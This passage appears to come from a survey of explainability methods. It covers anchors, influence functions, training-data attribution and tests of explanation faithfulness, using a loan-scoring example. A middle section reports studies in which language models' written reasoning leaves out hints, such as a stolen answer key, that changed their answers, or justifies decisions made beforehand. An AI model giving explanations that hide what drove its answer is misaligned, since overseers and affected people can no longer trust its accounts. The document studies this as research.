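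A counterfactual is a change that would have altered the decision. An anchor is a rule listing facts that were enough to produce the decision, almost regardless of everything else. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed the method in *Anchors* because they were concerned that people might misapply LIME's explanations to new cases. If LIME shows that "not" counted in favour of a positive prediction for "This movie is not bad", a reader may expect the same in other sentences. The anchor for that prediction is the pair "not" and "bad", so it's clear which sentences the rule covers.

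Two numbers describe a rule *A*. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the explained case, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it:

precision(*A*) = P[ *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* ]

coverage(*A*) = P[ *z* satisfies *A* ]

The cases *z* come from a sampler that varies the original, as in LIME. The explainer searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, usually 95%.

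The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Suppose the sampler draws incomes of 20, 30, 40 and 50, debts of 10, 20 and 30, and both values of the flag, all equally often. Of the three possible first conditions, "flag is 1" has the highest precision, at 50%, and the search continues from there:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision for "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100% | 29% |
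| Flag is 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Flag is 1, debt at least 20 | 33% | 75% |
| Flag is 1, debt at least 20, income below 40 | 17% | 100% |

The last rule holds for any applicant, because the score is then always below 50 + 40 − 40 = 50. But it doesn't cover every refusal. The bank also declines a late payer with an income of 25 and a debt of 15, who scores 45 but is outside the rule.

With a real model, the explainer can't calculate precision exactly, so it estimates it by running the model on samples. It keeps sampling for the apparent best rule and its closest competitor until the estimates show with enough confidence which is better. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the ten best rules at each step, so that one poor early choice doesn't ruin the search. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the standard software for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because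 coverage takes a lot of computation.

Anchors can reveal flaws in a model. Given a photograph of a dog, a system that answers questions about images needed only the word "What" to answer "dog" to most questions, including one about a toenail in a flowchart. But the rules depend on the sampler. If hardly anyone in the loan data earned 40 or more, "flag is 1, debt at least 20" would reach 95% precision, and the rule would no longer include the income condition. The Alan Turing Institute also warns that dividing continuous features into ranges creates arbitrary thresholds.

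A precise rule may cover very few people. On data about former prisoners, the average anchor for a neural network's predictions covered 1.1% of cases. Rules are longest for borderline predictions. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age group and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that users learn little from such a rule beyond how close the case is to the boundary, and that LIME may be more useful there.

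They also tested anchors on 26 students with some knowledge of machine learning, who predicted a model's output for new cases and could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of an income model, students with an anchor answered 43% of cases and got all of those right, while students with LIME answered 89% and got 68% of those right. On the prisoner data, both groups were right about 98% of the time. With a second explanation, LIME was slightly ahead on the income model and anchors were far ahead on the prisoner data. The clearest benefit of anchors is that they helped students recognize when not to guess.

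### From a prediction back to the training data

Counterfactuals and anchors take the model as given, but an explainer can also look for the training examples that led to a prediction. These differ from prototypes, which *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes as examples that characterise a class. The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. This is far too slow to repeat for every example, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts an older statistical method that estimates the effect without retraining.

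Let *R*(θ) be the average loss, or error, over *n* training examples, and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. If one example *z* gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) instead, where *L* is the loss on one example. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where the slope must again be zero:

∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small move, ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) is roughly ∇*R*(θ̂) + *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how *R* curves. Because θ̂ was a minimum, ∇*R*(θ̂) is zero. Ignoring products of small quantities leaves

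Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

By the chain rule, the loss on the explained case *x* then changes at the rate

influence of *z* = −∇*L*(*x*, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/*n*. A negative influence means that more weight on *z* would reduce the error on *x*. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

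Suppose the bank learned the constant 50 in the loan formula by averaging five values from past cases: 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. For an average, Δ is ε times the example's distance from the average. Removing the 60 should therefore change the constant by −⅕ × 10 = −2, and the applicant's score from 40 to 38. Recalculating the average without the 60 gives 47.5 and a score of 37.5, so the estimate is close even with only five examples. This calculation can track the score rather than the loss because *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence for any differentiable measure of a model's behaviour.

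The Hessian is the main obstacle for larger models. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the method needs its inverse. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the matrix by approximating the product of *H*⁻¹ and the explained case's gradient once, then combining the result with each training example's gradient.

One of their tests used a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed 20 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made many mistakes about children. The cause wasn't obvious from its parameters, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction for one misclassified child as the next most influential examples. The model was a logistic regression,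 a simple type that meets the method's mathematical assumptions.

### Estimates against actual retraining

Neural networks don't meet those assumptions. Their loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes, but their network had only 2,616 parameters.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) extended the check to larger networks. On images of handwritten digits, the correlation was as high as 0.95 for a similarly small network but only 0.24 for ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, it was below 0.15. The ImageNet figure is hard to interpret because the retraining results were unreliable. Training for longer without removing any photographs could change the loss considerably, which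 may have hidden the effect of removing one.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, attributed most of the mismatch to comparing influence functions with retraining from scratch. Retraining can lead to a different minimum, while influence functions estimate a small adjustment to the existing network. Bae and colleagues therefore compared the estimates with the results of a procedure that starts from the trained network and makes it worse on one example while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. For five networks trained on digits, the estimates' correlations with these results were between 0.81 and 0.99, compared with −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch.

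Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions correctly measure something other than how a prediction would have differed if the developer had never used a training example. They argue that this measurement is useful for finding mislabelled examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, came much closer to answering that original question. They fix the network's starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same training set always produces the same model. Their software then works backwards through every training step to calculate how changing each example's weight would affect the final prediction. To test it, they removed a random 1% of the examples and retrained, repeating this with different random sets. For an image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B,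 it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

These are by far the best results against real retraining, but the Gemma test covered only instruction tuning, a late stage that teaches a model to follow requests, and not the much larger text collection from which it first learned. MAGIC also needs a separate pass back through training for each prediction, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training itself. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this compute by measuring weighted combinations of many predictions in one pass and estimating the individual results from them. Their two methods beat the alternatives with the same number of passes, but the language model they tested had only 92 million parameters.

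### Which text taught a language model its answer?

For large language models, researchers still mostly rely on approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts Bae and colleagues' reformulated question. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) creates two versions of the model, one adjusted to make the text it generated more likely and one to make it less likely, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two.

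*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways researchers evaluate such rankings. They retrain the model on part of the data and compare the results with the predictions, as Ilyas and Engstrom did, or they check whether texts known to support an answer rank first. The paper also found that redundancy makes attribution harder. If hundreds of web pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing. A similar problem arises with occlusion when either of two features is enough for a refusal.

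A training text can also score highly because of an irrelevant similarity. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, didn't check whether the top-ranked texts had the property that mattered. If a model answers a chemistry question in French, the ranking might favour texts that share only the language. And finding an influential example doesn't guarantee control over the model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers filtered the training data or changed how much each example counted.

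This leaves room for abuse when the result affects who is blamed or paid, for example in paying the owners of training texts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim. For now, a ranking of a large model's pretraining texts is better treated as a list of candidates to investigate than as proof of where an answer came from.

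An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual, preferably one that accounts for the side effects of each change. A loan officer who wants to know which conditions were enough for the refusal, and which other applicants they apply to, is better off with an anchor. Both methods need only the ability to query the model. Finding the training examples that led the model to count a late payer's debt twice requires its training data and parameters, so usually only the bank or its supplier could do it.

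## Can a language model explain its own output?

Asking a language model to explain its answer is the easiest way to get an explanation, but the model can write a false explanation that reads as well as a true one.

Suppose a bank replaces the loan formula with a language model that scores applicants in the same way. Before declining an applicant, the model might write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought: "50 plus 30, minus the debt of 20, minus the same 20 again for late payment, makes 40." This text becomes part of the model's input, so the steps can influence the decision. They explain the decision faithfully if they did influence it and leave out nothing else that did.

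The bank could instead ask the model for its reasons after the refusal. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the decision, so it is faithful only if it correctly reports what did. The model can still use the activations it computed while deciding, but it can just as easily write what an outsider would guess from the application and the result.

A bank could train a second model to write reasons for the first model's loan decisions. Those reasons can be faithful only if the second model learns from evidence of what changes the first model's output. If it learns from reasons that loan officers wrote, it will give the kind of reasons a loan officer would give, regardless of how the first model made its decision.

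### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. They biased the model's prompt in ways such as including worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern. The model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning contained other justifications and left out the pattern.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, disclose what influenced their answers. The test added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

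*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. The hints included a citation of a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and an answer purportedly from a stolen answer key. Young counted only the 10,276 cases where the answer switched to the hinted option. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

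It did in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. The models acknowledged the supposed stolen key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model. Judging the same texts by a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The differences between models and between hints within one study are therefore more informative than any single rate.

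In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint also appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgment, which seems too strong because the prompt only asked them to select an option, not to give reasons. Still, someone who sees only the final answer usually wouldn't learn of the hint.

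Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging an explanation by whether it mentions a hint. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, since any short text leaves out most of what a network computed. They sampled many responses per question from three small models and measured the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, that chance was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples barely raised it.

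The distinction is fair, but it does little to help the person who receives the explanation. If the bank refused an applicant because of the late-payment flag and the explanation mentions only debt, every sentence in it may be true, but the applicant still doesn't learn why the bank refused, even if another sample would have mentioned the flag.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another way to test written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it got 6%. That wasn't one of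 the options, and the model picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so in this case the answer did depend on the written steps.

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies by task. When researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, the answer changed more than 60% of the time for algebra problems but less than 10% of the time for three sets of school science questions. The model could evidently answer most of the science questions before writing any reasoning.

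Lanham and colleagues also tested whether reasoning improved accuracy for some reason other than its content. Replacing the text with rows of dots, which gives the model as many tokens to compute over, didn't improve accuracy compared with no reasoning. Paraphrasing the text hardly reduced accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact wording. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model, which could answer more questions without reasoning.

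Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in correct reasoning by Gemma-2-9B, a small model, and made it continue from the error:

| Task | Accuracy without planted errors | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics errors were changed numbers or operations, while the others were misleading statements, so the table compares different kinds of error. But the pattern held when Jia and Mu matched the error types. Misleading statements in school mathematics led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for numerical errors in harder arithmetic.

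The model sometimes corrected the planted error, which it could only do by using the text, so a low rate doesn't always mean that it ignored the text. Jia and Mu point out that a high rate shows that the text influences the answer, but not that the text describes the computation inside the model.

### A story or the computation?

A model's written reasoning may be a story that accompanies a computation happening elsewhere, or it may be part of the computation, because the model can't do the task without writing down intermediate results.

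*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can make a decision before writing the reasoning for it. The researchers studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a tool. A linear probe could decode the decision from the activations with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, between 7% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model's reasoning then often justified the new decision.

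A theoretical argument also supports the other reading. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must produce a token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that filler tokens such as dots let the model do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into the text.

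Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found evidence for both readings in the same models. They stopped the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the final answer by applying a probe to the activations, forcing the model to answer at once, and having a second language model read the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, long before the second model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model both began near chance and improved together. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the contrast was weaker, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

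Even on easy questions, a model may be checking an answer it already favours rather than pretending to think. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected large shifts in confidence. At least these passages seem to reflect something happening inside the model.

Probe results need careful interpretation, though. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than predictions from the text alone, and 0.976 at the end, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rise suggests that the reasoning led to the decision, but the paper warns that activations at the end may just contain what the model has just written. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises the related problem that a probe may be detecting the next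 word instead of a settled decision. In its main experiments, a probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. Detecting the next word doesn't explain decisions that a probe can read before any reasoning begins.

Most of these findings are consistent with each other if the right reading depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. This is a problem for explaining routine decisions, because a capable model can add up a loan score from four small numbers without writing anything, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel internal paths. A written sum may then have little to do with how the model reached the result.

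A language model's written reasoning can leave out a cause of its answer even when the model relies on that reasoning to reach the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can influence an answer partly by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions them. The model then follows its written steps, but the text doesn't reveal why it took them.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

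A different test measures whether a reader can use the explanation, regardless of how the model produced it. If the explanation is right about what mattered to the answer, it should help the reader predict the model's answer when the question changes. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

Suppose the bank's language model declines the applicant and explains, "The debt is more than half the income." A reader applies this reason to four changed applications. The model still subtracts a late payer's debt twice, so a debt of 15, for example, gives 50 + 30 − 15 − 15 = 50:

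| Change | Reader expects | Score | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 40 | Approved | 50 | Approved |
| Debt falls to 15 | Approved | 50 | Approved |
| Income falls to 25 | Declined | 35 | Declined |
| Late-payment flag cleared | Declined | 60 | Approved |

The reader is right in three cases out of four, so the explanation has a precision of 75%. The miss reveals what it left out, which is that the limit of half the income applies only to late payers. But some of the 75% might be due to the reader's own guesswork. A reader who knows only about the refusal, and expects the same decision each time, gets one case right, or 25%. The explanation has therefore closed 50 of the 75 points that were missing:

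(0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning how often a model's answers to related questions matched what a reader would expect from its explanation. For example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it didn't. On yes-or-no questions like these, precision was about 80%. Having the model write its reasons before the answer rather than after made no clear difference. Precision was also almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found the explanations (about 0.02), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make those explanations more accurate.

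Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the improvement over guesswork, using the formula above. They tested 18 models, up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Five other language models acted as the reader. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. Perfect scores weren't possible, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But for Qwen3-32B, one model they checked, the explanations reached only 36%, when the ceiling was about 78%.

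Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five readers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

To test whether models have information about themselves that outsiders lack, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes scored slightly lower in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, the score fell from 30.2% to 28.0%. Given the question and the answer, another model could have supplied most of what made the explanations useful.

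A stated reason can also lead to correct predictions without being the real one. In the earlier reminder-letter example, everyone with a late-payment flag had received a letter. The explanation "I declined you because of the letter" would therefore lead to correct predictions for every real applicant, even though the formula never used the letter. Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from real data to keep them realistic, which makes this kind of mistake harder to detect.

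The test also works best when there are only a few possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation for its news summaries is that they should include the key event. A reader can expect a summary of an article about the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the summary's wording.

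### Training models to report on themselves

To check what a model reports about its own workings, researchers need to know the right answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore gave GPT-4o new preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice, such as between flats or between loans, using five random weights for features like ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights. When they asked how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that its choices implied. The correlation was only 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

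The researchers then trained the model on the correct weights for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlation rose to 0.74. The training also improved the model's reports about preferences it already had, which matters more for ordinary use.

Training a model on choices might also teach it to describe those choices, so none of this requires the model to look inward when it answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only to begin its responses to certain prompts with particular words. Afterwards, the model could also answer questions about what its first word would be. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. For someone who wants an explanation, the accuracy of the report matters more than how the model arrived at it.

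In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and recorded what it answered when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Before training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted any change. The trained copy was right 83.4% of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 58.1% after being trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B.

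The copy is technically a second model, because the original stays unchanged. Its advantage may come more from similarity to the original than from self-knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe the learned features inside Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. Either way, the training data came from experiments on the model being explained, so there is more reason to think these explanations are faithful than if they had been copied from people's reasons.

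*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains a model's reasoning directly. The model answers a question with and without a planted cue, such as an expert's opinion. A second model reads the reasoning given with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without it. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites the reasoning to say that the cue influenced the answer. The model may still follow the cue if its reasoning discloses this.

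For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the score for detecting a cue's influence from the reasoning by about 35 points. Predictions for general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance, improved by only about 2 points. The gains didn't carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for one. The model seems to have learned to disclose one kind of influence rather than to explain its answers more accurately in general.

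## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

A reader can check an explanation of the loan formula by hand, but not one of a large neural network. Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't solve the problem. As Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. People can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to interpret a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

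Some researchers compare explanations with the words in a text that people marked as supporting the right answer. But a model can reach the right answer from other evidence, and the marked words don't show why it made a wrong prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that explainers that score well on tests of the model itself often miss the words that people marked. These explainers may still be correct, because the model may not have used the evidence that people would use.

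Measuring whether explanations help people doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

Without an answer key, researchers have to assume something about how faithful explanations behave. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three such assumptions in the literature, and each has exceptions:

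- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. In the reminder-letter example, a formula that used the letter instead of the late-payment flag would give every real applicant the same score, but for a different reason.
- Similar cases with similar predictions have similar explanations. Bodria and colleagues describe a stability measure based on this, the largest value of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖ among cases *x*′ near *x*, where *e* is the explanation. An explainer that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable and useless.
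- Each part of the input contributes independently. Debt and the late-payment flag don't.

Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

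Most measures of this kind change the input and compare the model's response with the one the explanation would lead us to expect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three of them, all of which use a number *s* that rises with the model's support for the decision being explained. For the refused loan, *s* can be 80 minus the score, which gives 40 for the declined applicant and 0 for the reference applicant. This makes the negative attributions positive.

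Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the output:

infidelity = E[ ( φ·*I* − [ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ] )² ]

Here *I* is a random change to the input, φ·*I* is the effect that the attribution φ predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual effect. Lower values are better. If the change consists of resetting features to the reference applicant's values, the predicted effect is the sum of their attributions:

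| Features reset | Actual fall in *s* | Predicted by occlusion | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Late payments | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| All three | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Which method scores better depends on the changes the test makes. If the test resets one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have (0 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 16.7. If it resets all three together, occlusion has an infidelity of 100 and the Shapley values have 0.

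Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, from DeYoung and colleagues, apply to a set *R* of features that an explanation picks out as important:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the chosen features alone nearly reproduce the model's support for the decision. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the support collapses without them. In the loan example, removing a feature again means resetting it:

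| Features chosen | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 10 |
| Debt | 30 | 20 |
| Late payments | 30 | 20 |
| Income and debt | 20 | 30 |
| Income and late payments | 20 | 30 |
| Debt and late payments | 10 | 30 |

Income and debt tie on sufficiency, because either one alone moves the reference applicant's score from 80 to 70. Debt ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because resetting it lifts the declined applicant's score to 60, while resetting income lifts it only to 50. All pairs of features tie on comprehensiveness, because resetting any pair gives a score of 70, but debt and late payments rank highest on sufficiency.

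The measures can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-feature model and three explanations of one of its predictions, and infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different explanation first.

An explainer's scores also depend on the model it explains. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model on human rights judgments with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty changed neither the model's performance nor its bias, but it worsened the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations in all five training runs. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. A good score on one model is therefore weak evidence that the explainer will score well on the next version of that model.

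### Deleted pixels and retrained models

Removing features often produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a classifier fails on a photograph full of grey holes, it may have failed because the holes hid the important parts or because it wasn't trained on images with holes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how large this effect is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs evidently still contained most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

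In the ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", the explainer ranks the pixels in every training and test image by importance. The researchers replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the explainer is supposed to be.

Some popular methods did poorly. On three large image collections, removing the pixels that plain gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest did less damage than removing random pixels. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Squaring the attributions before ranking them made all three methods slightly better than random. Two other methods did far better. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image, then one averages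 their squares and the other takes their variance.

Retraining creates a new problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one that was explained. Suppose the bank removes the late-payment flag from its records and trains a new model. That model can learn the same thing from the reminder letters, so its accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would then count the flag as unimportant, although it made the original formula subtract the debt a second time. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They suggest removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last redundant feature is gone.

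Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a more serious objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished heatmap can't add any information about the model, because the blurring doesn't use the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result of ROAD, a later variant designed to fix some of ROAR's faults, in 78 of 81.

The likely reason is the shape of the holes. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large one. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed were still 71% accurate, but only 28% accurate when the missing half was one random rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the model. This also casts some doubt on the two methods that did well in the original study, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these tended to remove whole objects.

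Song and colleagues also prove with a small example that ROAR can score the less informative explanation higher. The input is two coin flips, and the right answer is always the first flip. One explainer correctly reports which flip the model relies on, which for some models is the second. Another always reports the first flip, regardless of the model. Without the first flip, the input no longer contains the answer, so the explainer that ignores the model gets the better ROAR score.

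### Scrambling the model

One can also test an explanation by changing the model instead of the input. If the explanation stays the same after the model has lost everything it learned, it can't have been about what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

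Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. The heatmaps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's heatmap by Grad-CAM's, barely changed even when every weight was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird, but the outline would appear even if it hadn't.

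The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the heatmap shows the signs of the attributions. A bird was still visible in the heatmap after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. However, many attributions changed sign almost immediately, so pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it. The bird remained visible because integrated gradients multiplies average slopes by the input's difference from the reference, and with a black reference this makes the picture appear in the heatmap whatever the slopes are.

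These tests became influential, and some researchers used them to rule explainers out. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network responds to it, and its heatmap should look like a trained network's. They therefore put two objects in each picture, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided Backprop now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, passing as clearly as the plain gradient did. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a careful version of the test may be too easy to pass to separate good explainers from bad ones.

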